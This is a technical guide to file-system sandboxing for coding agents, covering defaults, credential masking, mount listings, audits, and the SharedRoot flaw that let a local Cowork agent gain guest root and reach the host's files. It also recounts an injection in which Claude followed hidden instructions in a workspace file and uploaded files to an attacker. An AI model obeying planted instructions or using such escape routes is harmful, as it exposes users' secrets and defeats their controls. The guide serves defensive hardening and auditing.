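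A separate setting, `workspaceAccess`, controls the main workspace. With `none`, the agent gets an isolated workspace and cannot see the one on the host. OpenClaw mounts the host's workspace as read-only with `ro` and as writable with `rw`. This setting doesn't affect the extra folders, so ana can't make everything read-only by setting it to `ro`. Changes to the mounts take effect only after she recreates the sandbox.

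OpenClaw argues for mounts over a list of allowed paths in the harness because a mount's access mode applies to every process in the container. A harness check would miss a file that a shell command or library opened directly. This is a good argument against harness checks, but not against Seatbelt or Landlock, which also cover child processes.

By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can already read the payment documentation. Adding its folder with `--add-dir` also lets them write to it, so ana should use the option only if she wants that, or add a rule that denies writing.

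### Default access in current products

Most coding agent sandboxes give commands broad read access but narrow write access. The table shows the documented default access for commands in each product. For products that leave the sandbox off by default, it shows the access in a standard mode once the user turns the sandbox on.

| Product and mode | Sandbox on by default? | Can read | Can write | Network | Date of documentation |
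|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Almost the whole computer | Working directory, a temporary directory and added directories | Asks about new domains | October 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex, `workspace-write` | Yes | Files across the computer | Workspace | Off | Undated |
| Gemini CLI on macOS, `permissive-open` | No | Broad access | Project directory | Open | Undated |
| xAI's agent, `workspace` profile | No | Everywhere | Working directory, `~/.grok/` and temporary files | Open | Undated |
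| Docker Sandboxes, `sbx run` | Yes | Current directory, sometimes the skills store | Current directory, sometimes the skills store | Only destinations that the policy allows | Undated |

OpenAI describes `workspace-write` as the default mode for local work, and according to its configuration guide, network access stays off unless the user enables it. The read access listed in that row is based partly on a news report, Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*, which says Codex can read files on the user's computer. The Gemini CLI row comes from Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, and a copy of Google's *Sandboxing in the Gemini CLI* shows how to turn on the sandbox with a flag, an environment variable or a setting.

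In the code editor Zed, the agent's terminal commands can also read most of the file system but write only inside open projects. NVIDIA reports that Cursor, another coding agent, uses Landlock and two other Linux security features, but doesn't say which paths Cursor makes accessible by default.

Several of these products have a stricter mode. Gemini CLI's `strict-open` profile restricts reading as well as writing. The `strict` profile in xAI's *Sandbox* limits reading to the working directory and system paths, blocks the network for child processes, and is meant for code the user doesn't trust.

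In Codex, ana could write a permission profile such as this one:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop-only"

[permissions.shop-only.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.shop-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

Commands could then write to `shop` and read the paths that common tools need, but they could not access `payroll`, because no rule allows it. The last line denies access to files whose names end in `.env`. On Linux, Codex may search for those files only down to the depth ana sets, before the sandbox starts, so deeper files could stay readable.

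If the older `sandbox_mode` setting appears in any active configuration file, Codex uses the old sandbox settings and ignores the whole profile. Ana might then believe she had blocked `payroll` when commands could still read it.

### Narrowing what Claude Code can read

Ana has to turn on Claude Code's sandbox before any of its settings protect her files. She can do this with the `/sandbox` command or with `sandbox.enabled` in a settings file. If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it exit instead.

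Even with the sandbox on, commands can read ana's credential files by default. Two lists of paths change this. `denyRead` blocks reading, and `allowRead` opens paths inside a blocked area. To block her home directory but keep the project readable, ana could put this in `shop/.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env"],
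      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The dot stands for the project only because it is in the project's settings file. In ana's personal settings file, it would stand for `~/.claude`, and the agent could not read the code it was supposed to fix. She would also need to add folders such as nvm's to `allowRead` if the shop's tests used them.

The `.env` entry is there because allowing Claude to read the project also lets it read any secrets inside, as the programming blog Arrange Act Assert points out. Whether the entry works depends on how Claude Code resolves the overlap. In October 2026, the rule for the narrower path applied, so the `.env` entry would take effect. But in the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, `allowRead` took precedence over `denyRead`, so the file would presumably have stayed readable. Ana can check her version by putting a harmless value in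 `.env` and asking Claude to print it with `cat`.

Arrange Act Assert also says that only a `denyRead` entry stops a shell command from reading a file, and that a permission rule such as `Read(./.env)` affects only Claude's own file-reading tool. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code merges paths from permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. A `denyRead` entry has no effect on the file-reading tool, though. Writing both rules keeps shell commands and the file-reading tool from reading the file, whichever account is right for Ana's version.

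A single setting for the common case, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, also stops sandboxed commands from reading home directories and mounted volumes, except for the working directories and a few other listed paths. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, it also makes Claude's file tools refuse paths outside the working directories. For ana, this would block reads of `payroll`, `notes`, `.ssh` and any folder she later creates in her home directory. If a build needed a tool stored there, she could add its folder as a working directory, but sandboxed commands could then change the tool as well as run it.

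Claude Code combines the path lists from different settings files, so a developer could add an `allowRead` entry that reopens a folder their company's administrator had blocked. The `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` setting prevents this by accepting `allowRead` entries only from the administrator.

### Denying and masking credentials

Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so ana must name each one. Under `sandbox.credentials`, she can list files and environment variables and choose what happens to them. In `deny` mode, commands can't read the listed files, and Claude Code removes the listed variables before each command starts. Any settings file can add a denial, and no other settings file can cancel it.

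Denying a token also stops programs that need it. The alternative, `mask`, gives commands a placeholder instead. Suppose ana masks `GH_TOKEN`, a variable that holds her GitHub token, and allows the real value to be sent only to `api.github.com`. When a command in the sandbox sends the placeholder in a request to GitHub, the sandbox's proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, replaces it with the real token before passing on the request. If a hostile script sends the placeholder to any other server, the proxy doesn't replace it, so that server doesn't receive the token.

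The proxy has to decrypt the request to replace the placeholder with the real token, and decryption requires an experimental setting. If the setting is off, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login, so the tool fails without leaking the token. But if ana doesn't specify which hosts may receive the token, the proxy sends it to every domain on her allowed list.

Masking a file works differently on Linux and macOS. On Linux, commands read a copy that contains the placeholder. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file, so a program that logs in with it stops working. Ana can also give a pattern that marks the secret part of a file, which leaves the rest readable. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux skips the entry by default, so commands can read the real file. Anthropic recommends changing this to `deny` if the pattern might miss a secret in the file.

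Masking prevents a command from stealing the token but not from misusing it. If the token can delete a repository, a command in the sandbox can send GitHub a request to delete it, and the proxy will add the real token. So Ana should still give the agent a token with few rights.

### The argument over broad read access

One reason to let commands read almost everything is that developers' tools are scattered across the file system, as makandra's list shows, and an agent that can't read them fails in ways that are tedious to diagnose. Another is that reading a file doesn't change it, and a script that reads ana's key can't pass it to an attacker without a way to send it. By default, Codex gives commands no network access, and Claude Code starts with an empty list of allowed domains.

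This defence works only where network access is restricted. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile and xAI's `workspace` profile both allow broad file reading and open network access, so a command that reads a secret could also send it anywhere.

Even a perfect network block doesn't keep data on the laptop if the model is hosted, because the harness sends each command's output to the provider's servers. This can expose private data even without an attacker. If the agent searches ana's home directory for a database setting, the results may include lines from `payroll`. She agreed to send the provider the shop's code, but not her employees' salaries, which she may have no right to share. The harm depends on what the provider stores and who can see it.

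The network defence also weakens as ana approves domains. If she allows `github.com` so that the agent can push code, an attacker with an account there could use it to receive stolen files. Anthropic warns about this risk with broad domains. It also says that its proxy, by default, checks only the requested server's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program might disguise a connection to a forbidden server as one to an allowed server.

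Ana's SSH key is a good test because a coding agent might need it. Many developers push code over SSH, which requires Git to prove that it holds the key. On Linux, Git can do this inside Claude Code's sandbox once Ana allows connections to the server. The sandbox may block the connection to ssh-agent, a program that holds keys in memory and uses them on request, so Git may have to read the key file itself. In that case, pushes can fail if Ana denies access to `.ssh`.

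On a Mac, convenience is no reason to let sandboxed commands read the SSH key. Git can't connect over SSH from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even if ana has allowed the server, because the connection can't authenticate to the sandbox's proxy. Sharing the key would expose it without making `git push` work.

The exposure is serious on both systems. Claude Code still normally runs `cat` without asking, so one mistaken or injected command could put the key in the conversation and send it to Anthropic. A stolen key also keeps working after the session ends, until ana removes it from every machine that accepts it. A passphrase would reduce the danger, but Git would then need the passphrase or ssh-agent to use the key.

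She can deny access to the key and still get the code pushed. The simplest way is to push it herself. She could also switch the repository to HTTPS and mask the token, which works on either system if the token is in an environment variable. Masking won't work for the SSH key because SSH never sends the key, so the proxy has nothing to replace.

Another option is to run Git outside the sandbox by adding its commands to `excludedCommands`. makandra did this because its agents sometimes needed to merge or rebase branches. But excluded commands run with the user's full access and can contact any server, so ana should exclude only the Git commands she needs.

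Docker Sandboxes handle SSH differently. By default, if ssh-agent is running on the host, Docker forwards its socket into the virtual machine. Processes there can use ssh-agent to sign a login, but they can't read the private key, so a hostile script couldn't copy it for later use. The script could still log in to other machines as ana while the sandbox is running, if the network policy allows the connection. If the agent doesn't need SSH, ana should turn forwarding off.

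## What listing commands show from inside

A settings file describes what commands should be able to reach, but it can be wrong without warning. Codex, for example, ignores Ana's whole permission profile if an older setting is active. She can check by having the agent list files from inside the sandbox, but each listing command reads from a different source, and some omit what she is looking for.

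### What each command reads

`ls` reads the entries of one directory without opening the files. It leaves out names that begin with a dot, so an agent won't see `.ssh` or `.env` unless it runs `ls -a`. With `-l`, `ls` also looks up each entry's size, owner and permissions, which can fail even when `ls` can read the names.

`find` lists a whole subtree, including names that begin with a dot. When it can't enter a directory, it prints an error and continues. Scripts often discard these errors by adding `2>/dev/null`, which makes a blocked directory look like an empty one.

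`mount` and `df` list file systems instead of files. `mount` prints where each one is mounted and with what options, and `df` prints how full it is. On Linux, the most complete list is in `/proc/self/mountinfo`, which doesn't exist on macOS. The kernel generates this file when a process reads it. `self` refers to the process reading the file, so the agent gets a description of its own file tree. According to the manual page *proc_pid_mountinfo(5)*, the file covers the mounts in the process's mount namespace, except any that lie outside the process's root directory.

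`df` is the easiest of these to misread. According to *14.1 df* in the GNU manual, it omits duplicate file systems by default, including bind mounts, and any that a later mount has covered. In configuration B, `/usr` and `/workspace` usually come from the same disk partition, so `df` may list `/usr` but not `/workspace`, the mount ana cares about most.

`df` filters out some mounts by design, and `df -a` turns this filter off. In a bug report archived by GNU (2014), a user complained that `df` did not list all the directories they had mounted from one remote file system. A maintainer closed the report because `df` is meant to show disk usage, and recommended `findmnt` for information about mounts. Some bind mounts still appear in plain `df` output. Another report, archived by GNU (2023), shows bind mounts of a network share listed with their source paths.

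### One line of mountinfo

In configuration B, the line for ana's project would look something like this:

```
412 398 259:2 /home/ana/shop /workspace rw,nosuid,nodev,relatime master:1 - ext4 /dev/nvme0n1p2 rw
```

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mount ID | `412` | The kernel's number for this mount |
| Parent ID | `398` | The mount it sits on, here the sandbox's root |
| Device | `259:2` | The number of the file system that holds the files |
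| Root | `/home/ana/shop` | The directory of that file system that appears in the sandbox |
| Mount point | `/workspace` | Where the directory appears, starting from the process's root |
| Mount options | `rw,nosuid,nodev,relatime` | Settings for this mount; `rw` means writable |
| Optional fields | `master:1` | New mounts below the original folder on the host can also appear here |
| Separator | `-` | The end of the optional fields |
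| File system type | `ext4` | A common Linux disk format |
| Mount source | `/dev/nvme0n1p2` | The disk partition |
| File system options | `rw` | Settings for the file system as a whole |

The options appear twice because one file system can have several mounts. If ana had shared `shop` read-only, the first set would begin with `ro`, but the last field would still be `rw` because her laptop has to write to that disk. The agent can write only if both fields have `rw`.

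The root field reveals ana's user name and where she keeps the project, which the rest of configuration B hides. The sandbox itself has no `/home` directory. If her laptop has a separate partition for `/home`, the field contains `/ana/shop`, which still includes her name. The agent can't use the path to open anything, since it doesn't exist inside the sandbox. However, the line goes to the model's provider as part of the command's output, and a project path sometimes includes a client's name.

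The same field tells ana whether she has configuration B or C. `mount` can't, because it prints this line in both cases:

```
/dev/nvme0n1p2 on /workspace type ext4 (rw,nosuid,nodev,relatime)
```

In `mountinfo`, the root is `/home/ana/shop` in B and `/home/ana` in C. The older file `/proc/self/mounts` also lacks the root field. `findmnt` prints the root in square brackets after the source. *Sandbox in Dev Container*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, has an example from a Mac user who was running the agent inside a container managed by Docker Desktop. `findmnt` showed the source of the workspace mount as `/run/host_mark/Users[/path/to/project]`. The user seems to have replaced the real path before posting. In ana's case, the brackets would probably contain `/ana/shop`, because home directories on a Mac are in `/Users`.

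A VirtioFS mount reveals less because the guest sees a label instead of the host path. *virtiofsd 1.14.0*, on Docs.rs, calls this label a tag. With the label `shopfiles`, the mount source is `shopfiles` and the root is normally `/`. This hides ana's user name unless she puts it in the label, but she also can't tell from inside the guest which host folder she has shared. To find out, she has to read the virtual machine's configuration on the host.

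### Names, listings, contents and changes

If the agent reports that it "can see" `payroll`, it might mean that the name appears in a listing of ana's home directory, that the agent can list the files in `payroll`, that it can read `salaries.csv`, or that it can change that file. Each needs its own test, because one can be true when another is false.

Directory permissions produce the most confusing cases. The read bit on a directory lets a process list the names in it, but passing through to the files takes the execute bit. Suppose ana runs the agent under a separate user account, and that account can pass through `/home/ana` and has permission to read `salaries.csv` itself. The results then depend on the account's permissions for `payroll`:

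| Permissions on `payroll` | `ls payroll` | `cat payroll/salaries.csv` |
|---|---|---|
| `---` | Permission denied | Permission denied |
| `r--` | `salaries.csv` | Permission denied |
| `--x` | Permission denied | Prints the file |
| `r-x` | `salaries.csv` | Prints the file |

With `r--` on the `payroll` folder, the agent can see the file's name but can't open the file, and `ls -l` prints question marks in place of its size and owner. With `--x`, the agent can't list the folder, but it can read the file if it has the name, which it could find in a script or a log, or guess. The salary data may therefore be readable even when the agent can't list `payroll`.

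Permission bits don't explain every refusal. *virtiofs mounted filesystems & SELinux*, on Red Hat's mailing list, describes a user who shared the host's `/home` with a guest through VirtioFS but could not list a directory in it, even as the guest's root user. The cause was SELinux, a Linux security system with its own rules. Loriedo reported a similar case with the container software Podman on Windows, where the user's home directory was mounted in a container at `/jeff` but `ls /jeff` failed with "Permission denied". In both cases the host's directory was already mounted, and changing the security settings could have made it readable without another mount.

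A process needs write permission on a file to change its contents, but it needs write and execute permission on the directory to create, rename or delete a file there. An agent that can't edit a file may therefore still be able to delete it and put another in its place.

In the Cursor user's mounted workspace, the agent's commands could create empty files and directories but got "Permission denied" when they tried to write text to a file, even one they had just created. The same commands worked in `/tmp`. Cursor's log showed that its Landlock rules allowed writing in the workspace. The first reply attributed the errors to mismatched file ownership, but further tests showed that the sandboxed process and the files had the same owner. The user then suspected a conflict with the file system that Docker Desktop uses for shared folders, but nobody in the thread had confirmed this. If the user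 had tested only with `touch`, which creates an empty file, the workspace would have seemed writable.

A mount listed as read-only can still become writable. The *Filesystem mounts* documentation for Lima, a program that runs Linux virtual machines, warns that one of Lima's machine types can't enforce read-only VirtioFS mounts because the guest may remount them as writable. virtiofsd, a program that serves VirtioFS shares from the host, has a `--readonly` option that blocks writes on the host's side, where the guest can't change the setting.

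The most direct test is to attempt the operation on a harmless file. Shell checks such as `test -r` aren't a good substitute. Landlock can't restrict the system call behind this check, so `test -r` may report that a file is readable when `cat` can't open it.

### The same listing in configurations A, B and C

Configuration A mounts the whole host read-only with `shop` writable, B mounts only `shop`, and C mounts ana's home directory by mistake. Suppose `shop` contains `.env`, `.git`, `package.json` and `src`, and the agent runs these commands:

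```
ls /
ls -A /home/ana
ls -A /workspace
cut -d' ' -f4-6 /proc/self/mountinfo
```

The option `-A` works like `-a` but leaves out `.` and `..`, the entries for the directory itself and its parent. The last command prints the root, mount point and options of each mount. The table gives the expected output, with only the mount that holds the project in the last row:

| Command | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
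| `ls /` | `bin boot dev etc home lib lib64 media mnt opt proc root run sbin srv sys tmp usr var` | `bin dev lib lib64 proc usr workspace` | `bin dev lib lib64 proc usr workspace` |
| `ls -A /home/ana` | `.ssh notes payroll shop` | No such file or directory | No such file or directory |
| `ls -A /workspace` | No such file or directory | `.env .git package.json src` | `.ssh notes payroll shop` |
| `cut ...` | `/home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop rw,...` | `/home/ana/shop /workspace rw,...` | `/home/ana /workspace rw,...` |

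Only the last two commands give different results in B and C. In A, the listing of `/home/ana` is the same as on the laptop itself and doesn't show that only `shop` is writable. Ana would have to look at the mounts, where `/` has the option `ro`.

The mount list doesn't show limits set by Seatbelt or Landlock, because their path rules don't change what is mounted. If ana blocks `payroll` with such a rule, she has to try opening a file in the folder to confirm that it's blocked.

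On Windows, the listing may include the computer's own drives. Claude Code's sandbox runs there only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows, and WSL2 makes the C: drive available at `/mnt/c` by default. Sandboxed commands can read almost everything by default, so if ana uses Windows, she should include `ls /mnt/c/Users` in her check.

### What an empty or refused listing leaves open

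A listing may show more when a user with more rights runs it. In Claude Cowork's local virtual machine, a writable mount exposed the whole host and was meant to be accessible only to the guest's root user, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. `mountinfo` reveals such a mount better than `ls` does, because it includes mounts the process has no permission to enter. It still omits mounts outside the process's root directory, so a full check of a virtual machine needs a second listing from an administrator's account in the guest.

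A later mount can also cover an earlier one. In a bug report archived by GNU (2017), a user mounted one temporary file system at `/tmp/1/2`, then another at `/tmp/1`. The second covered the first, but `/proc/mounts` still listed both. When the user created a new directory at `/tmp/1/2` and ran `df` on it, `df` printed the size of the second file system with the name of the first.

Ana would encounter this if she mounted an empty temporary directory over `payroll` in configuration A. She could confirm that the empty directory is on top by checking the parent IDs in `mountinfo`, because when two mounts have the same mount point, the upper one has the lower one's ID as its parent.

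The agent may also have access to services that don't appear as folders. Configuration B doesn't restrict the network, so if ana keeps the payroll records in a database on her laptop, a command in the sandbox could connect to it even though no listing shows a payroll file. A password on the database would help, unless it is also in the shop's `.env` file.

Some services appear as socket files, but seeing the file doesn't prove that the service works. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting* guide describes this for ssh-agent. On Linux, recent versions of Claude Code use a seccomp filter, which blocks selected system calls, to stop sandboxed commands from creating the kind of socket they need to reach ssh-agent, even if they can access its path. Git then reports that ssh-agent is unreachable or that permission was denied, and neither message identifies the filter as the cause.

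According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, bash commands in Cowork's cloud sessions run in a temporary sandbox on the company's servers. `ls /` lists that sandbox's files and nothing from ana's laptop. But if she has connected `shop` in the desktop app, Claude can still read its files through the app.

### Published listings from real agents

In January 2026, the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude Cowork to "Write a detailed report about the Linux container environment you are running in". He posted the result as *Linux Container Environment Report* (simonw, 2026).

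The report describes an Ubuntu guest with a 10 GB system disk and a second 10 GB disk for session files. The session's `mnt` directory held `.claude`, `.skills`, `outputs` and `uploads`. According to the report, these were host folders that the guest mounted through bindfs, a program that can show a directory at a second path with different permissions. The report lists 927 GB of available space for `.skills` and attributes this to the host's disk, which is reasonable because the guest's own disks were only 10 GB each.

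The model wrote all of this itself, including the tables and the directory tree, which look like command output. It presumably ran commands to fill them in, but Willison's post doesn't include what those commands printed, so a reader can't check whether the model copied a value correctly or left out a mount.

At least one part of the report appears to be wrong, a diagram that shows the whole virtual machine inside a bubblewrap sandbox. A commenter asked whether bubblewrap shouldn't be inside Ubuntu, and the report's process list supports the commenter, because it shows bubblewrap as process 1 and Claude Code as process 5. Willison had also told Claude Code to examine the application's files on his Mac, and it concluded that the application starts the virtual machine through Apple's virtualization framework. The model inside the guest couldn't see the host, so it had to guess how the outer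 layers fitted together.

Another commenter, tfriedel, posted two accounts of Cowork on Windows. The first drew on the application's files and logs on the host, including a log entry that listed five mounts for a session, which were the four folders in Willison's report and one for plugins. The second was the model's report from inside the guest. The model concluded that each session had its own virtual machine, but it also described `/sessions` as holding a home directory for each session, which suggests that sessions share a virtual machine. It called a folder named `/smol` "unknown, likely internal tooling". The first account lists a disk image on the host called `smol-bin.vhdx` and describes it as a small disk of utilities.

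Pluto Security quotes configuration files, log lines and command output separately from its interpretation, so readers can judge each. For example, it quotes the error "socket(): Operation not permitted" from a failed network command and attributes the block to gVisor. Willison's report instead mentions seccomp filters, which can cause the same error. The output shows that the command failed, but not which mechanism stopped it.

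These accounts describe Cowork running on the user's own computer, but cloud sessions have since become the default. According to Anthropic, the local virtual machine on Pro and Max plans now handles only tasks that users started on their devices before 6 October 2026. A user who repeats Willison's prompt today will therefore probably get a description of a different machine.

### Auditing a sandbox

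Ana can check her setup in a few minutes. She first writes down what the agent should have access to, before looking at what it does have. For configuration B, it should have `/usr` read-only, `shop` writable at `/workspace`, and no other host folders.

Next, on the host, she creates one harmless marker file outside the workspace and another inside it:

```
echo "outside 4817" > /home/ana/audit-outside.txt
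echo "inside 2096" > /home/ana/shop/audit-inside.txt
```

Then she asks the agent to run these commands with its bash tool:

```
cat /proc/self/mountinfo > mounts.txt
find / -name 'audit-*.txt' 2> find-errors.txt
cat /home/ana/audit-outside.txt
```

The first command saves the mounts to a file in the workspace, because the harness may shorten long output. The second searches the whole tree for the markers and keeps the errors. Ana shouldn't add find's `-xdev` option, because it would keep the search on one file system and skip a VirtioFS share. The third tries to read the outside marker at its usual path.

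In A, `find` prints both `/workspace/audit-inside.txt` and `/workspace/audit-outside.txt`, and `cat` works. In B, `find` prints only the inside marker, and `cat` fails. In C, `find` prints the outside marker, but `cat` fails. The inside marker shows that the search worked. If `find` prints neither file, something is wrong with the test, and ana has learned nothing about the sandbox.

She should read the tool's raw output and `mounts.txt` herself, since the model's summary could contain mistakes like those in Willison's report. She then compares the mounts with her list and tries to explain any extras. If she relies on path rules, she needs a marker in every folder she wants to protect, because the rule for `payroll` may work while the one for `notes` has a typo. The markers should never contain real secrets, because the output goes to the model's provider.

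Some tools watch for blocked paths, but they can miss a constructed view. One such tool, *clash 0.6.1* (source code on Docs.rs), searches the output of bash commands for "operation not permitted" and "permission denied", but not for "No such file or directory", the error that configuration B produces.

Anthropic documents a similar check for Claude Code. The user asks Claude to run a few commands, including one that uses `touch` on `~/sandbox-probe`. If this creates the file even though the home directory isn't among the writable directories, the user should delete it and run `/sandbox` to see whether the sandbox is on and its required programs are installed.

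Ana needs to have Claude run the commands rather than type them herself at Claude Code's `!` prompt. Anthropic warns that commands a user types there usually run outside the sandbox, so `cat /home/ana/audit-outside.txt` would probably print the marker even if the sandbox was working.

Claude may also offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and she should decline. In some permission modes, or if one of her rules already allows the command, Claude retries it without prompting her. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` before the audit turns these retries off. She should also check that no test command matches an entry in `excludedCommands`.

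Ana should repeat the test with Claude's file-reading tool, which the sandbox doesn't cover, and add a permission rule if the tool opens the outside marker. *claude code permissions sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, says the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

An audit covers only the configuration on the day it is run, because an update, an edited settings file or a newly approved folder can change the result. Apache Magpie's *secure agent setup* therefore includes a test of what the sandbox denies as an installation step, and claude-sandbox, a sandbox project for Claude Code, has a scripted check that returns an error code if any test fails. A team can run such a script automatically after each change. A program can also detect a folder that appears mid-session by monitoring `/proc/self/mounts`, since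 the kernel signals any change to that list of mounts, according to *proc_pid_mounts(5)*. The program has to run in the same mount namespace as the agent's commands, or it will monitor a different list.

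## The assumption that only shared folders can be reached

An audit covers only the paths that somebody thought to test. For the rest of her laptop, ana assumes that the agent can reach only `shop` because she shared nothing else. Makers of agents reason this way too. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that, apart from the folders mounted in Cowork's virtual machine, "nothing else on the host is visible". *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who similarly wrote in October that the local virtual machine worked by "mapping in just the data you explicitly added to your session".

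The conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The sandbox's actual mounts match what the user chose.
2. If a virtual machine holds files that only its administrator should open, the agent's account in the guest can't open them.
3. Every tool the agent uses runs behind the boundary.
4. A program that checks a path before opening a file then opens the file it checked.
5. The agent can't use a control socket, a file-like endpoint through which a process gives orders to a service outside the sandbox.
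6. The sandbox is running.

### Do the mounts match the user's choice?

In July 2026, researchers at the company Accomplish AI described a problem they named SharedRoot, in which an agent could reach files outside the folder shared with it. They connected one folder to a new local Cowork session on a Mac and sent a short message. According to Oren Yomtov, the company's principal security researcher, the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without triggering a permission prompt.

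According to The Hacker News, which saw the details before publication, Cowork attached the Mac's entire file system to the virtual machine through VirtioFS, with read and write access. Only the guest's root user could open this mount. Cowork runs each session under an ordinary user account, so a normal session could use only the folders the user had connected. But a known flaw in the guest's Linux kernel let the agent gain root access and open the mount.

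The Cowork application runs as the logged-in user, so through the mount, even root in the guest could reach only files that user could open on the Mac. On a Mac that ana shares with ben, ana's session could have exposed her payroll, notes and SSH keys, but not ben's private files.

The exposure needed both the broad mount and the kernel flaw, as this table shows for a session in which ana connected only `shop`:

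| What the host shares with the guest | The agent has an ordinary account | The agent becomes root in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Only `shop` | `shop` | `shop` |
| `shop`, plus the whole host read-only and hidden | `shop` | Can also read everything ana can read |
| The whole host, writable and hidden | `shop` | Can read and change everything ana can |

Accomplish AI's main remedy is to share only the folders that the user connected, as in the first row. Its fallback is to mount the host read-only, which would protect ana's files from changes but still let an agent with root access read her keys. The program on the host would also have to enforce the read-only setting.

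Neither the news reports nor Anthropic's public descriptions explain why Cowork shared the whole host, but convenience is a likely reason. Users can approve more folders during a session, and if the host is already attached, a service in the guest can make a new folder appear without changing the virtual machine's settings. It is safer to add a share for each approved folder, or to have a program on the host fetch individual files on request.

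Anthropic also lets companies restrict which folders employees may connect to Cowork. That helps when someone picks a whole home directory by mistake, but it probably would not have helped here, since no user had chosen the hidden mount. Anyone assessing a similar product should ask to see the virtual machine's share settings on the host as well as the application's folder list.

### Who was exposed, and whether Anthropic fixed it

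Accomplish AI estimated that SharedRoot affected about 500,000 people who ran local Cowork sessions on a Mac, but The Hacker News doesn't explain how the company calculated this. The estimate counts people who used the vulnerable setup, whether or not anyone attacked them. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, found no confirmed attacks. The researchers tested the problem on their own Mac, but did not name the affected versions or establish whether it also worked on Windows.

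News reports conflict on whether Anthropic patched the problem. The Hacker News writes that the estimate covers users affected before a patch, but also that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix. Techzine refers to people who used Cowork locally before "Anthropic's update". The Next Web writes that users were exposed until the issue was addressed, but also that anyone who still runs the agent locally remains exposed.

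These accounts are consistent if the "patch" was a change of default. Cowork now runs new sessions in the cloud, where the virtual machine has no mount of the user's Mac, so the problem doesn't arise there. Such a change would leave the local virtual machine unchanged.

Anthropic's statements don't settle the matter. Its help page on Cowork's architecture confirms that Cowork runs in the cloud by default and says the hypervisor isolates the local virtual machine from the host, but doesn't mention SharedRoot or the mount. Felix Rieseberg, the employee whom Willison quotes, said Cowork moved to the cloud because the local version used disk space and battery, reduced performance, and stopped working when users closed their laptops. He did not present the move as a security fix.

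Until Anthropic says it has removed the mount, people with local sessions should assume it is still there. SOCRadar advises them to prefer cloud sessions, keep local ones away from sensitive files, and replace any credentials a vulnerable session may have exposed. If ana had to keep working locally, she could also run Cowork from a separate Mac account that can open only `shop`. The hidden mount would then expose little beyond the project, even if the agent became root in the guest.

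According to SOCRadar, the researchers reported that Anthropic treated their further recommendations as defence in depth, meaning extra layers behind a main one. This view has some merit, because the kernel flaw was in Linux and the attack depended on several conditions. But the main layer in this design was the hypervisor, and the mount let an attacker bypass it without breaking it, so narrowing the mount would have repaired the main layer.

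### Separation between users inside the guest

The hidden mount was safe only while ordinary users in the guest could not become root. The guest's kernel enforces this limit by applying file permissions and deciding who may act as root. A single serious kernel bug can let an ordinary user become root.

Yomtov argues that installing kernel updates faster can't be enough, because people keep finding flaws of the same type in Linux, and a product is exposed to each one until its maker ships a corrected virtual machine. "Patch this one and you've fixed this one," he told The Hacker News. He is right about the design, but updates still matter because they shorten the time during which a published flaw works, and using a published flaw takes attackers much less effort than finding a new one.

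The severity scores for the kernel flaw are also a poor measure of how serious it was in Cowork. According to SOCRadar, Ubuntu rated the flaw 6.7 out of 10 and the Linux kernel's maintainers rated it 7.8. The scores differ because the two groups made different assumptions about what an attacker needs. Both scores describe a flaw in Linux, where becoming root normally exposes one machine, but in Cowork the flaw also exposed the Mac outside the guest.

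In its May 2026 account, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's virtual machine had six main isolation mechanisms. Two operated outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if the agent became root. Anthropic kept the other four "deliberately minimal" because it expected the outer two to provide most of the protection. This division is reasonable if the outer mechanisms limit which host files the guest can obtain. But because the whole host was shared, protecting ana's other folders depended on the mechanisms inside the guest.

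Another of Cowork's protections runs inside the guest. An outsider had reported an attack in which a malicious file in a user's workspace carried hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its services. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic responded by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to its API only if they carry that machine's session token. An agent with root access in the guest could presumably tamper with the proxy, so this fix also depends on the separation between users.

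Accomplish AI recommends making root harder to obtain by setting stricter limits on which kernel features a session can use. This makes a failure less likely, but some limits have to hold even if a failure occurs. For those, a designer should assume that the agent has root in the guest and list what it could then reach. Anything on that list that the user didn't share needs a control on the host.

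### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so other limits apply to the rest of the agent's tools. The table follows Anthropic's documentation of October 2026:

| What runs | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Shell commands and their child processes | The operating system, through the sandbox |
| The Read, Edit and Write tools | Permission rules, which Claude Code checks before the tool runs |
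| The WebFetch and WebSearch tools | Permission rules; the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit WebFetch |
| Hooks, status line commands and language servers | Only the user's own access rights |
| Local MCP servers | Permission rules for Claude's calls; the server itself has the user's full access |
| Computer use, in which Claude controls the screen | A permission prompt for each application |

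An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Suppose ana installs a local one that searches her notes. Claude Code starts the server on her laptop with her full access. If she then blocks `notes` in the sandbox, `cat` can't open a note there, but the agent can still have the server open one. Whether the server would also open `payroll` depends on how its author wrote it.

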